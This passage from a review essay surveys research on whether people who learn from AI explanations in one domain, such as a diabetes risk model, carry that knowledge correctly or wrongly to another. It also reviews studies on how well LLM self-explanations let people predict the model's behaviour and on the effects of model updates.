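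The conditions were also favourable, because Spitzer and colleagues left out borderline images, taught only with cases that the network had classified correctly, and made sure that the highlights matched the experts' own markings. A clinic that used a model as a teacher would have to check its explanations in the same way, or novices could learn the model's mistakes. In an exploratory study, *(X)AI as a Teacher*, Spitzer, Goutier and colleagues (2024) also found that novices improved as they went along. Improvement alone isn't evidence that explanations helped, since the people without highlights in the larger study improved too.

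### Analogies to everyday things

Teaching people an original domain takes time, and an analogy could avoid this by starting from something they already know. *Opening the Analogical Portal to Explainability* (He, Balayn and colleagues, 2024) tested this idea with 280 people, most of whom had no knowledge of skin cancer. Participants judged whether each of 14 skin lesions was malignant, first on their own and then after seeing an AI's advice, which was right for 10 of the lesions.

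The AI's explanations referred to visible features of the lesion, such as streaks or dots. One group saw a short label for each feature, such as "strong evidence". Another saw a full sentence, for example that a certain type of streak is definitely a sign of malignancy. A third saw the same kind of sentence followed by an analogy, such as a beak being a definite sign of a bird. A fourth could click a button to see the analogy, and a fifth received the AI's advice with no explanation.

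The analogies did not improve understanding. When participants matched features with diagnoses at the end, the four groups with explanations scored between 0.52 and 0.58 out of 1, with no significant difference. The analogies did not improve people's reliance on the AI either. The table covers cases where a participant's first answer differed from the AI's advice.

| Explanation | Final answer correct | Switched when the AI was right | Kept own answer when the AI was wrong |
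|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 53% | 32% |
| Short label | 49% | 49% | 48% |
| Full sentence | 65% | 70% | 35% |
| Sentence and analogy | 51% | 54% | 39% |
| Analogy on request | 55% | 58% | 43% |

People who saw the full sentence without an analogy did significantly better on the first two measures than people who saw it with one. They also tended to follow the AI when it was wrong, although the groups did not differ significantly on this. Across all 14 lesions, every group got between 62 and 65 percent correct, below the AI's 71 percent.

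Only about a quarter of the people who always saw analogies found them helpful, compared with about half of those who could ask for them. People most often complained that they could not connect the everyday example with the medical one. One participant said the analogies stated the obvious.

The design of the analogies may explain this. He et al. sorted 37 analogies by how strongly they linked two things, then randomly picked one of the right strength. Readers therefore learn from the beak only that streaks are strongly linked to malignancy, which they have already read, and knowing more about birds won't help them judge the next lesion. In the older experiments on analogy, by contrast, the general's plan for capturing the fortress contained the solution to the tumour problem.

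The experiment leaves open whether better analogies would help. He and colleagues suggest taking them from subjects closer to medicine, adapting them to the person, and offering them only when someone needs them. A related disease model that the person already understands would be a much closer source than a bird, because it would share inputs and factors with the new model. People would then have something specific to carry over.

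### Conditions that favoured transfer

The clearest gains came when the two domains shared a lot and the explanation stated the few things that changed. Bo and colleagues and Wang and colleagues both fitted their explainers with a penalty on each difference between the domains, so that most factors would stay nearly the same. This made the explanations slightly less faithful. The average error for house prices rose from $48,500 with separate lists to $53,800 with the list of changes, and R² for the particle explainers fell from 0.89 to 0.88.

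Neither team directly tested whether fewer changes are easier to learn, though this seems plausible. The health explainers changed more than the particle explainers, and people found them harder, but the two applications also differ in subject, in how much people already know, and in whether any factor changes sign. A designer could separate these influences by inventing several target explainers with the same inputs, in which one, three or five factors differ from the original. At each level, half the participants could see the changes stated and the other half a separate list.

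The two domains in each experiment also came from the same dataset and shared most or all of their inputs. Wang and colleagues don't expect their method to work between subjects as different as house prices and health, or where the two sets of factors have no simple proportional relation. They also exclude images, sound and language, unless researchers can first reduce them to a few meaningful features, and they say the method does not currently extend to generative AI. They tested only two domains at a time. With a third or fourth disease, people would have to remember several sets of scales as well as the original factors, and testing whether they could would require a longer study.

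Finally, the participants had passed the screening and were earning bonuses, so less numerate or less motivated people may gain less. Wang and colleagues suggest giving people who are less comfortable with numbers simpler explanations that leave out minor factors and require no multiplication. The nurse could get a note saying that age counts for more in the heart disease model and that high blood sugar slightly lowers its estimate. The note would warn the nurse about the factor most likely to cause a mistake, though it would not be enough to calculate an output. An experiment could compare the note with the full table of scales by asking participants for the direction of each effect as well as numerical predictions.

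## When explanations from one domain mislead in another

A nurse who has learned the diabetes explainer can make mistakes about heart disease in several ways. The nurse may apply a correct explanation too widely and assume that high blood sugar raises both estimates. The diabetes explanation may have been wrong, so the nurse carries a false belief into the second domain. Or the explanation may be correct, but the nurse takes in only the parts that fit what they already believed. All of these can lead to the same wrong answer about a patient, but they need different remedies.

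### Pricing a flat in Chemnitz

The best evidence that experts carry explanations from one domain into another comes from *Expl(AI)ned* (Bauer, von Zahn and Hinz, 2023). Through a German real estate association, the researchers recruited 153 people who had worked in the industry for an average of 13.8 years. These experts saw ten facts about each flat and estimated its listing price per square metre. Only three facts varied: the city (Frankfurt or Cologne), whether the flat had a balcony, and whether the Green Party's share of the district's vote was below, near or above the city average.

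The experts first estimated how many euros each of these three facts added to the price or took away. They then priced eight more flats. Some experts had no help, some saw an AI's price prediction, and some saw the prediction with an explanation. The explanations came from SHAP, a common method that shows how much each input raised or lowered a prediction compared with an average case, much like the partial amounts in the particle explainers. Afterwards, all the experts worked without help as they estimated the effects of the three facts again and then priced one flat in Chemnitz, a mid-sized city in eastern Germany.

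Chemnitz, which was not in the AI's training data, has a very different housing market. Bauer and colleagues found that the most important predictors of price there differed considerably from those in Frankfurt and Cologne. In the two western cities, the explanations showed that a high share of Green voters added about €652 per square metre and a low share took off about €613. Experts who had seen those figures seem to have applied the same pattern to Chemnitz.

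| Green voters in the Chemnitz district | No help | Prediction only | Prediction and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few | €4,752 | €5,141 | €3,140 |
| Many | €5,231 | €4,600 | €6,092 |
| Difference | €479 | −€541 | €2,952 |

For the district with few Green voters, experts who had seen explanations gave estimates that differed from those of both other groups at the usual 0.05 significance level. For the district with many Green voters, these differences were significant only at the 0.1 level. The estimates of experts who had seen predictions without explanations did not differ significantly from those of experts who had no help.

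The last row suggests that the experts did more than copy the old pattern. The explanations for Frankfurt and Cologne showed a gap of €1,265 between high and low Green shares. Experts who had seen them estimated a gap more than twice as large in Chemnitz, where flats cost much less. But the size of the Chemnitz gap is uncertain, because each expert priced only one flat there, so the estimates for high and low shares came from different people. The sample sizes in the analysis imply that 59 experts saw explanations, so each of their averages probably rests on 20 to 30 estimates.

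Bauer and colleagues also found that the effect came mainly from the experts whose beliefs about Green voters had changed the most. This fits the idea that the explanation changed a belief, which the experts then used in Chemnitz. However, the explanation influenced how much people changed their beliefs, so the experts who changed theirs more may differ from the others in other ways too. Researchers create the same problem when they select participants after assigning them to groups.

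The experiment shows spillover, but it does not show that the spillover did harm. The groups did not differ significantly in how far their Chemnitz estimates were from the actual prices, though with so few estimates, the experiment could have missed a real loss of accuracy. The experts may also have been sensible to use the pattern from other German cities as a starting point if they knew nothing about how Green voters relate to prices in Chemnitz. To test for harm, researchers could ask each expert to price several Chemnitz flats for which the old pattern gives a clearly wrong answer.

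### Learning what one already believes

Experts who saw explanations changed their beliefs about the three facts by an average of €299, compared with about €166 in each of the other groups. They learned more from some explanations than from others. Bauer and colleagues counted an explanation as agreeing with an expert if the expert already believed that the fact's effect went in the direction shown, which happened about half the time. The table gives their estimates of how far an expert's belief moved for every €100 in the explanation.

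| Expert's confidence in the earlier belief | Explanation disagreed | Explanation agreed |
|---|---|---|
| All experts | €30 | €47 |
| Low | €34 | €45 |
| High | €15 | €45 |

Confident and unconfident experts responded about equally to explanations that agreed with them. But explanations that disagreed moved confident experts only a third as much as explanations that agreed. Among unconfident experts, the difference between the two was not significant.

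Bauer and colleagues call this confirmation bias, the tendency to accept information that supports a belief more readily than information that contradicts it. They argue that a rational learner would give an explanation the same weight in both cases. But someone with 14 years of experience may have good reason to distrust an explanation that gets the direction of an effect wrong, especially since nobody told the experts whether the AI's predictions were right. The experts did treat the two kinds of explanation differently, but this is a bias only if their confidence was misplaced.

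Their other experiment gives a clearer case of misplaced confidence. In an investment game, 607 laypeople could keep 10 units of money or invest them with a borrower, who then either repaid them, leaving the investor with 20, or kept everything. Participants saw ten traits of each borrower, such as competitiveness, patience and agreeableness. They made 10 decisions alone, then 20 with an AI's prediction of whether the borrower would repay. Finally, they decided about the first 10 borrowers again without help, and without being told that these were the same people. The experiment varied whether the predictions came with explanations, which used LIME, a method whose output people can read in much the same way as SHAP's. The table shows the percentage of decisions that earned the investor the most money.

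| | Before | With the AI | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 60.3 | 63.1 | 62.7 |
| Predictions and explanations | 60.7 | 57.5 | 56.5 |

The explanations made people's decisions worse, even after the AI was removed. Much of the harm came from decisions about the most competitive borrowers. Participants already distrusted these borrowers at the start, investing with 56 percent of them compared with 70 percent of the others. The explanations showed that competitiveness lowered the AI's predictions of repayment, and participants then relied on the trait far more. When the AI predicted that one of these borrowers would repay, participants who saw explanations overruled it 46.5 percent of the time, compared with 21.2 percent for those who saw only the prediction. Yet the most competitive borrowers repaid almost as often as the others, at 77.4 percent compared with 79.8 percent.

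Agreeableness shows the opposite pattern. Participants relied on this trait most at the start, but it hardly affected the AI's predictions. They gave it 45 percent less weight while they could see the explanations, then went back to their old habit when the explanations disappeared. So the explanations had a lasting effect only where they supported an existing belief.

The size of the loss depends on how many borrowers repaid. Nearly four in five did, so someone who always invested would have made more correct decisions than either group, and more than the AI, which was right about 69 percent of the time. Anything that made people more suspicious was therefore likely to cost them money. If fewer borrowers had repaid, the same suspicion might have helped.

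The investment game showed lasting harm within one domain, while the property experiment showed that beliefs carried over to another domain but not that this made anyone less accurate. Bauer and colleagues describe how the two effects could combine in hiring. If an explanation counts being female against an applicant, recruiters who already think women are less productive might become more certain and apply that belief to other jobs. Recruiters without that prejudice might ignore the explanation, so the two groups' views would diverge further. This prediction is plausible, but neither experiment tested it.

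### Copying factors when nothing else is available

The property experiment recorded the experts' prices but not their reasoning, so it can't show how they arrived at their Chemnitz estimates. The interviews by Wang and colleagues give some idea of what people do in this position. In the study that changed the inputs, 14 students thought aloud as they worked. One who had no explanation of the target domain thought its factors looked similar to the original ones and copied them all across. For inputs that the two domains did not share, the student used whatever factor had been in the same position on the original screen. Another did much the same but adjusted the numbers by around 10 percent.

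Copying by position can cause large errors. In the air pollution version, air pressure has a factor of −1.8 and temperature, which replaces it, has a factor of about 1.3. If a student gives temperature the old factor for pressure, their estimate will fall by 18 on a day 10 degrees warmer than average, when it should rise by about 13. A 10 percent adjustment would barely help, because the sign is wrong.

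Students who saw a separate explanation of the target domain did not need to copy, but three of them mistakenly treated inputs with similar factors as related. That inference is unsafe partly because a factor's size depends on the unit of measurement. If researchers recorded the same patients' heights in metres instead of centimetres, the factor for height would be 100 times larger.

These interviews show that the mistakes happen, but not how often. The students also had to enter a number for every case, so anyone without information about the target domain would probably use the closest thing they knew, even if they doubted that it applied. A study could distinguish participants who are guessing from those who believe the same factors apply by letting them answer "I can't tell" or asking how confident they are. A nurse who reuses the diabetes factors but says it is only a guess is much less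 likely to act on the result than one who is confident in it.

### Why explaining encourages people to generalize

Psychologists have found a more general reason why explanations might lead people to overgeneralize. When people explain something, they tend to look for a broad pattern that it fits. *The Role of Explanation in Discovery and Generalization* (Williams and Lombrozo, 2010) showed this with drawings of eight robots of two made-up types, glorps and drents. Body shape was an obvious clue to a robot's type but worked for only six of the eight. Foot shape worked for all eight, since glorps had pointed feet and drents had flat ones, but this pattern was harder to notice because every robot's feet were different.

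In the first experiment, 75 people explained why each robot might be of its type and 75 others described each robot. Both groups had 50 seconds per robot. Afterwards, 26 of the explainers reported the foot rule, compared with 6 of the describers. The describers mentioned feet more often but were less likely to see what the feet had in common. More of them gave body shape as the rule instead, 40 compared with 14. But they were better at recognising the robots that fitted the body rule when these appeared among similar new ones.

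A second experiment, with 240 people, compared explaining with thinking aloud. Everyone knew in advance they would have to classify new robots, so the instruction to explain was no longer a hint that there was a rule to find. Forty-eight of the 120 people who explained reported the foot rule, compared with 16 of the 120 who thought aloud.

In these experiments, looking for a broad pattern helped because a perfect one existed. Williams, Lombrozo and Rehder (2013), in *The Hazards of Explanation*, tested what happens when the pattern has exceptions. They asked 240 people to learn which of ten vehicles were "Daxes" and which were "Kezes". Features suited to a cold climate, such as heavy insulation, mostly belonged to one type, and features suited to a warm climate mostly belonged to the other. The pattern held for every vehicle in one version of the task but failed for two of the ten in the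 other. Each vehicle also had its own colour, so people could classify them all correctly in either version by memorising the colours.

Participants classified all ten vehicles, learned the right answer after each one, and repeated this until they made no mistakes or had done 15 rounds. When the pattern had exceptions, 52 percent of the people who explained each answer never got all ten right, compared with 25 percent of those who thought aloud. When the pattern always held, people who explained learned slightly faster, but the difference was not significant.

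In a further experiment, 164 people learned which of ten individuals often gave to charity. Age and personality predicted the answer, either perfectly or with two exceptions each. This time the comparison group expected to explain the answers later but did not do so while learning. As before, explaining made no difference when the patterns were reliable and caused more errors when they were not. The extra errors were clearest for the exceptions and remained in the fifth and last round, although participants had seen the right answer every time.

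The nurse's six factors resemble the vehicles with exceptions. A nurse who asks why high blood sugar raises the diabetes estimate may conclude that signs of poor health raise a patient's risk of disease. That rule works for most inputs in both models, but it fails for blood sugar in the heart disease explainer. Williams and Lombrozo (2013) add that people who explain a pattern may use their prior knowledge to judge how far it extends. For example, a property expert might reason that Green voters tend to live in sought-after districts and expect the same in Chemnitz.

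The participants in these experiments had to produce explanations themselves, while the nurse and the property experts received them from a machine. Reading an explanation may not start the same search for a pattern. But researchers who study AI explanations often ask participants to explain things too. Chromik and colleagues had people write an account of how the loan model behaved, and Wang and colleagues asked which inputs mattered most and in which direction. These tasks could help people with the factors that stay the same and hurt them with the ones that change.

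Researchers could test this by asking half the participants to explain why each diabetes factor has a positive or negative sign and the other half to describe the factors, then testing both groups on heart disease. If explaining has the same effect here, the explainers should do at least as well as the describers on BMI and worse on blood sugar.

### Reading more into an explanation than it contains

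People also draw conclusions that an explanation doesn't support, even about the model it describes. Xuan, Small and colleagues, in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, studied this with 200 people online. They used four kinds of explanation:

- a display of the model's own structure
- a map of which combinations of inputs lead to which decision
- a list of how important each input is
- a counterfactual, meaning the smallest change to a case that would change its outcome

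All four were faithful to the models, which were simple enough for people to inspect directly. For each explanation, participants judged one statement about something it showed and one about something it left unspecified. For example, a counterfactual may show that an applicant would have received a loan with a higher income. It does not show whether income is the model's most important input, though a reader could easily assume it is.

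The importance list and the map were the easiest to understand, but people most often drew unsupported conclusions from them. Participants drew fewer such conclusions from the counterfactual and the model's structure, which they found harder. Confidence was a poor guide to these mistakes. People who correctly read what an explanation showed were more confident than those who did not, but people who drew conclusions about information it did not cover were also more confident than those who recognized that the information was missing.

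This is a problem for anyone who uses a clear explanation to help people transfer what they know. A table of diabetes factors is easy to read, but it doesn't specify whether those factors apply to heart disease. Xuan and colleagues did not test a second domain, so it is still a guess that people would be most likely to overapply the clearest explanations to other domains. A study could easily check this by adding a statement such as "This table shows how high blood sugar affects the heart disease estimate", with "not specified" among the possible answers. A screening test that asks only about information on the screen will pass people who are likely to assume that an explanation applies to another domain when it doesn't say so.

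### Wrong explanations that leave wrong knowledge behind

The explanations discussed so far were broadly faithful to their models. Incorrect explanations can also do lasting harm, even when the AI's answer is right. In *Don't Be Fooled*, Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues (2025) asked 160 people to identify the architectural style of buildings using an AI's advice and explanations in words, some of which were incorrect. People who received incorrect explanations with correct advice picked up flawed reasoning from them and did worse, both while working with the AI and when they later did the task alone. Spitzer and colleagues call this a misinformation effect.

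A hospital that checks only whether a model's predictions are right will miss this risk. Suppose the heart disease model correctly identifies a high-risk patient but its explanation gives the wrong reason. The nurse makes the right decision about this patient but learns something false, which may matter only with a later patient or a different model.

*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) objects to this experiment and to an earlier one in which incorrect explanations made people, especially non-experts, worse at classifying birds. Both measured how accurately people did the task, not how well they understood the model. Incorrect explanations may simply have changed how much people trusted the AI or relied on it. This objection is strong for results from the period when people had the AI's advice, but weaker for the later test, when they worked alone and had no advice to trust or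 ignore. Even so, the later test measured what people knew about buildings, and someone may have learned a false rule about architecture without forming any view of how the AI works.

The experiment also does not show whether the false rules would spread to a second domain, since people did the same task throughout. The Chemnitz results make this seem likely, because experts there used a belief they had recently learned from an explanation, and a false belief would presumably carry over in the same way. If both explainers share the error because the researchers fitted them together, the nurse will also see the false belief confirmed.

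### Telling the failures apart

A low score in the target domain could come from any of these failures. Researchers can often tell which one by also looking at results in the original domain and at what people believed before the study.

| Failure | Sign in the data |
|---|---|
| Applying a correct explanation too widely | People predict the model well in the original domain. In the target domain, they are right about factors that stayed the same and wrong about those that changed. |
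| Carrying over a wrong explanation | People repeat the explanation accurately but mispredict the model in both domains, in the direction of the explanation's error. People who saw no explanation make this mistake less often. |
| Distorting a correct explanation to fit earlier beliefs | People already make mistakes in the original domain, and the mistakes depend on what each person believed beforehand. |

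To detect a wrong explanation, a study must score people's answers against the model itself, not just the explainer. To detect distortion, it must ask people what they believe before they see any explanation, as Bauer and colleagues did with the property experts. One person can show several of these signs. For example, an expert may accept the figure for Green voters because it fits an earlier belief, then apply it too widely in Chemnitz.

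When people apply an explanation too widely, the obvious remedy is to tell them what changes between domains. Wang and colleagues' transfer explanation does this. It seems to have kept people closer to the right explainer for the two diseases, but not when the inputs changed.

A plain warning that an explanation covers only one domain would take less work. Xuan and colleagues suggest stating an explanation's limits or adding a second explanation to cover what the first leaves out, but they leave both ideas for others to test. The tutorial by Wang and colleagues included a warning for people without a target explanation, yet students in interviews that followed the same procedure still reused the original factors. This is a small reason to doubt that warnings work, but the students had no better information, so a warning might work better for people who are free to look something up or ask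 a colleague.

Feedback alone may not be a sufficient remedy either, as the experiments with vehicles and charity donors suggest. People there saw the right answer every time, and those who explained still held on to patterns that did not always work. Asking people to explain the exceptions may help if there is a better rule to find. In the second robot experiment, Williams and Lombrozo had 60 people explain two robots that broke the body rule and another 60 explain two that followed it. Ten people in the first group ended up relying on body shape, compared with 19 in the second. With the vehicles there was no better rule, and explaining made things worse. If no simple principle accounts for the blood sugar factor, it is probably better to tell the nurse to remember it as an exception.

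The best remedy for wrong explanations is to catch them before anyone sees them, by comparing the explainer with the model on many cases and asking experts to review the explainer. People did worse after incorrect explanations (the misinformation effect), which is a good reason to check first. But an explainer can be faithful on average and still include a bad factor that matters for only a few patients, and an expert can mistake a real quirk of the model for an error in the explanation. It is also unclear how well a later correction would work. To find out, researchers could give everyone the same wrong explanation, correct it for half of them, and then test both groups in the original domain and a new one.

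Distortion by earlier beliefs is harder to prevent, because the explanation is already correct. Bauer and colleagues suggest that managers openly discuss explanations that conflict with employees' beliefs and present the arguments for those explanations. They also suggest showing how the model behaves overall, so that people can't pick out the individual cases that suit them, but they tested neither idea. Wang and colleagues used factors that describe overall behaviour, but they did not compare people's answers with their earlier beliefs, so their results can't show whether describing overall behaviour reduces the bias.

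A more direct approach is for the explanation itself to address the mistaken belief. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) studied explanations that compare the AI's choice with the one a person would probably have made. According to its title, such explanations can improve people's own decision-making, but its hypotheses concerned learning, accuracy and overreliance, not transfer to a second domain. For the nurse, such an explanation might read: "You may expect high blood sugar to raise this estimate, as it does for diabetes. In this model it lowers the estimate slightly." The results from the property experts suggest using this approach first for beliefs that people hold with confidence, since ordinary explanations did least to change those.

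Bauer and colleagues also propose showing explanations of sensitive inputs, such as gender or race, only to a model's developers, not to its users. This could keep a prejudiced recruiter from finding support in an explanation, but it would also keep a fair-minded one from noticing that the model counts being female against an applicant. Someone else would then have to look for the problem and have the authority to fix it.

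## Testing transfer with language models that do many tasks

Suppose the clinic replaces the nurse's two risk models with a language model, a system that writes replies to whatever a person types. The nurse can ask it about diabetes, heart disease, drug doses or the wording of a letter, and ask for the reasons behind any answer. The reasons given for one answer may or may not apply to the next.

Researchers can't test this with a list of factors. Wang and colleagues exclude generative AI from their method. The models they explain turn a fixed set of measurements into a number, so one short list of factors covers every case in a domain. A language model takes in free text, in which a patient's age might appear as a number, a birth year or a remark about retirement. Researchers could put the same six measurements into a fixed template, ask for a yes or no, and fit a weighted sum to the answers,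 but the factors would describe only what the model does with that template.

A language model may also answer yes to a question on one attempt and no on the next, so researchers have to ask several times and record how often it gives each answer. Nobody can predict the exact words of a longer answer, but researchers can ask people to predict whether it will mention a particular thing. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (2025) gives the example of a model that explains that a news summary should include the key event. A reader can infer that the model's summary of a report on the opening ceremony of the Paris Olympics will mention the ceremony.

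### Predicting answers from an explanation

The main substitute for a list of factors is the model's own explanation of an answer. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) tested whether such explanations let people predict the model's answers to related questions, a property the paper calls counterfactual simulatability. The test is a form of forward simulation in which the explanation is in ordinary language and the test cases are new questions.

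In one of their examples, GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, answered yes when asked whether it is hard to get a BLT (a bacon, lettuce and tomato sandwich) in Casablanca. It explained that Morocco is a Muslim country where people don't commonly eat pork. Someone who reads this will expect another yes to the question "Is it hard to find pork belly in Casablanca?" GPT-4 answered no, so the reader's prediction was wrong even though the explanation and the inference from it were both reasonable.

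For each explanation, Chen and colleagues had language models write up to ten related questions. Human readers then decided what the explanation implied about each one, or that it implied nothing. They had to follow the explanation even where it was false, and use their own knowledge only to fill gaps. If the model had explained that omnivores can use chopsticks, the right prediction for "Can pigs use chopsticks?" was yes. The researchers then put the same questions to the model and calculated two scores:

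precision = predictions that match the model's answers ÷ questions for which the explanation implies an answer

generality = 1 − average similarity between pairs of those questions

If an explanation implies answers to six of ten questions and the model gives five of those answers, precision is 5 ÷ 6, or 83 percent. One way to measure the similarity of two questions is to divide the number of words they share by the total number of different words in both, ignoring filler words. "Is it hard to find pork belly in Casablanca?" and "Is it hard to find pepperoni in Casablanca?" share three of six words, so generality for these two questions alone would be 0.5. An explanation that also implied answers about other foods and cities would have higher generality.

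On yes-or-no questions that require several facts, precision was about 77 percent for GPT-3.5 and between 81 and 84 percent for GPT-4. These scores are not high, since a coin toss would match half the answers. Explanations written before the answer, as step-by-step reasoning, were no more precise overall than those written afterwards. To check that the score could detect bad explanations, Chen and colleagues made a model justify the answer it had not chosen, and precision fell from 83 to 38 percent.

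How convincing people found an explanation was almost unrelated to its precision, with a correlation of about 0.02. People's ratings agreed with one another much better, at about 0.38, so noisy ratings can't explain the result. Training a model to give explanations that people like may therefore not make it any easier to predict.

Both models are long out of date, but the method is still in use. Its main weakness is that nobody made predictions without seeing the explanation. A reader who knows only that GPT-4's answer about the BLT was yes might also guess yes for pork belly, so precision alone doesn't show how much the explanation helped.

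### Explanations from newer models

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, added the missing comparison. They tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 7,000 pairs of questions. Most came from standard datasets, including one on diabetes and one on heart disease, and the two cases in a pair differed in at most two facts, such as the patient's age. Five other AI models predicted the answer to the second question, once with and once without the explanation of the first answer. The measure is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

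share of the gap closed = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If the predictors are right 80 percent of the time without the explanation and 86 percent with it, the explanation has closed 30 percent of the gap to perfect accuracy (6 of 20 points). All 18 models' explanations helped, closing between 11 and 37 percent of the gap and raising accuracy by 4 to 11 percentage points.

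The benefit depended heavily on the subject. Explanations closed 43 percent of the gap for diabetes but only 6 percent for moral dilemmas about whom a car should hit. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let the car continue towards four men rather than swerve into four women, and explained that it was avoiding active intervention. With the sexes swapped, it had the car swerve into the men. Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading when all five predictors wrongly predict the model's second answer after reading it. This happened in about 15 percent of cases with the weakest model and in 6 to 9 percent with the larger ones.

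Some of the remaining gap cannot be closed because the models answer inconsistently. Mayne and colleagues asked two of them the same questions repeatedly and calculated how well a predictor would do by always naming the more common answer. Such a predictor would close 78 percent of the gap for one model and 91 percent for the other. The actual explanations closed about 35 percent for each, so inconsistency accounts for less than half of the remaining gap. A study with human participants needs the same calculation, or it will count the model's inconsistency as people's misunderstanding.

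The predictors in that experiment were AI models, and the evidence for people is weaker. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) asked 28 volunteers, mostly frequent users of language models, to predict GPT-4's answers to follow-up questions. Accuracy was 61.4 percent without explanations and 63.4 percent with them. If each figure rests on 700 answers, as the results suggest, chance could easily produce a difference of about 2.6 points, which is larger than the 2-point gain observed, even before accounting for the same people answering many questions. But average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale.

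The volunteers' written reasons help explain this. Explanations helped when they stated a rule that also covered the follow-up question. They helped little when the follow-up changed a condition that the explanation had left out, and sometimes a persuasive but irrelevant detail led people to abandon a correct prediction. An explanation that mentions only a patient's age wouldn't help the nurse with a second patient whose blood sugar is different, though it might make the nurse more confident.

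None of these studies tested transfer between domains. Mayne and colleagues used a diabetes explanation to predict another diabetes answer. To test transfer, researchers could use the same six measurements to describe patients, show people the model's explanations for diabetes, and ask them to predict its answers about heart disease. One comparison group would see the diabetes answers without explanations, and another would see no diabetes material. Researchers could also ask the model to state how its use of blood sugar differs between the two diseases. That statement would be a transfer explanation in words, but it might be as unreliable as the one about pork, so they would first have to check it against the model's answers.

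### Expecting ability in one task from success in another

Someone who can ask a language model anything has to decide what to use it for. Several studies have tested how people decide this, but they measure beliefs about where a model will be right, not understanding of how it reasons. The nurse could correctly expect good answers about heart disease without knowing how the model uses blood sugar, or could know exactly how the model uses it and think that the model is wrong to use it that way.

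In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) studied how seeing a model get one question right or wrong changes people's expectations about another. They call this the human generalization function. Participants recruited through Prolific had to pass two comprehension checks. They then estimated how likely an unnamed language model was to answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered a different question, and could revise their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 of these judgments on questions from 79 tasks, ranging from law to arithmetic.

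For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people didn't change their estimate. Vafa and colleagues therefore trained a small language model to find pairs that would change people's estimates, and used more of those. According to this model's predictions, people revise their expectations more often after a wrong answer (46 percent of the time) than after a right one (32 percent).

These habits can make a more capable model less useful. Suppose one model can do only arithmetic, and its users notice this and ask it nothing else, so they always get right answers. A second model can also do multivariable calculus but fails at single-variable calculus. Users who see it handle the harder subject assume it can do all three. If they ask equal numbers of questions on each, two-thirds of the answers will be right.

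Vafa and colleagues tested eight real models for this effect. Their score rises with confidence in answers that turn out right and doubt about answers that turn out wrong, and wrong answers count more when mistakes do more harm. For users who would rely on a model if they were at least 50 percent confident in its answer, GPT-4 scored best, at 0.569. For users who required 99 percent, GPT-4 scored worst, at 0.379, and Alpaca, a much weaker model, scored best, at 0.392. The second result is less certain because the gap is small. It comes from 500 sampled pairs of questions, and the trained model supplied the beliefs instead of people.

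Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, propose that people make such mistakes because they assume that what is hard for humans is also hard for AI. They gave 414 school mathematics problems to people and to ChatGPT 3.5. People got 67 percent right and ChatGPT got 82 percent, but ChatGPT did no better on the problems people found easy than on those they found hard.

Participants then predicted performance on these problems and were paid for accuracy. 222 of them predicted how a randomly chosen person would do, and 911 predicted how ChatGPT would do. People expected ChatGPT to do worse as problems became harder for humans, but its actual success rate didn't fall. The drop they expected was about half as steep as the one expected for a person. People also lost more confidence in ChatGPT when it failed an easy problem than when it failed a hard one, and gained more when it solved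 a hard problem than an easy one.

In a second experiment, 117 people decided 60 times whether to give a problem to a human or an AI, and learned each time whether their choice had succeeded. They then chose who would do ten more problems of each type. The table shows the success rates and the expected number of right answers for each final choice.

| | Easy for humans | Hard for humans | Right answers expected out of 20 |
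|---|---|---|---|
| Human success rate | 78% | 23% | 10.1 if humans do everything |
| AI success rate | 66% | 66% | 13.2 if the AI does everything |
| Best choice | Human | AI | 14.4 |

When the AI had a name and appeared to type its answers, 34 percent of participants gave it everything and 55 percent made the best choice. When the researchers presented it as a plain "black box", 15 percent gave it everything and 73 percent made the best choice. People seem to have been more willing to accept an unfamiliar pattern of strengths in something that looked less human. But handing everything to the AI lowered a participant's score by only about 1.2 right answers out of 20, so participants had little reason to correct the mistake.

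Dreyfuss and Raux also tested a real parenting-advice chatbot. They showed 905 current or expectant parents some of its failures that other parents had rated as useless. One group saw failures that a person might plausibly have made, such as answering a question about which car seat to buy with advice on where to install one. The other group saw stranger failures, such as answering the car seat question with advice on baby food. Afterwards, 49 percent of the first group and 39 percent of the second asked for a link to the chatbot. Most of the chatbot's answers were very useful, and a strange mistake did not mean it was worse overall.

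Current models would make far fewer mistakes on school mathematics, so these experiments are better evidence about people than about today's AI. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) also found that people expect an AI's different abilities to be correlated, even after seeing evidence that they aren't. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025), which studied choices instead of ability, participants predicted what GPT-4o would choose on a user's behalf. On average, their predictions were much closer to what people chose than to what GPT-4o chose.

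That last experiment is closer to a test of understanding, because participants had to predict what the model would do, not just whether it would be right. Participants in a transfer study could predict both. If the nurse predicts that the model will get a heart disease case wrong without being able to say which answer it will give, the nurse has learned something about its reliability but little about its reasoning.

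### When the model is updated

A new version of a language model may look identical on the screen but answer differently. For the user, the update works like a change of domain, because what they learned from the old version may not hold for the new one. The cases, the question and the inputs stay the same, but the model changes, and the user may not know that it has.

*A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019) showed that a more accurate update can make a person and an AI do worse together. Its experiments used an abstract game that was new to all the players, so that differences in experience would not affect the results. To take an invented example from the clinic, suppose the old version is wrong about 20 patients in 100, all under 40. The nurse has learned this, so she or he decides those cases alone, gets 18 of the 20 right, and accepts the model's answer for everyone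 else. The new version is wrong about only 10 patients, but they are all over 40. If the nurse keeps working the same way, the team's errors rise from 2 to 12.

| Right answers | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone, 100 patients | 80 | 90 |
| 20 patients under 40, nurse decides | 18 | 18 |
| 80 older patients, nurse accepts the model's answer | 80 | 70 |
| Nurse and model together | 98 | 88 |

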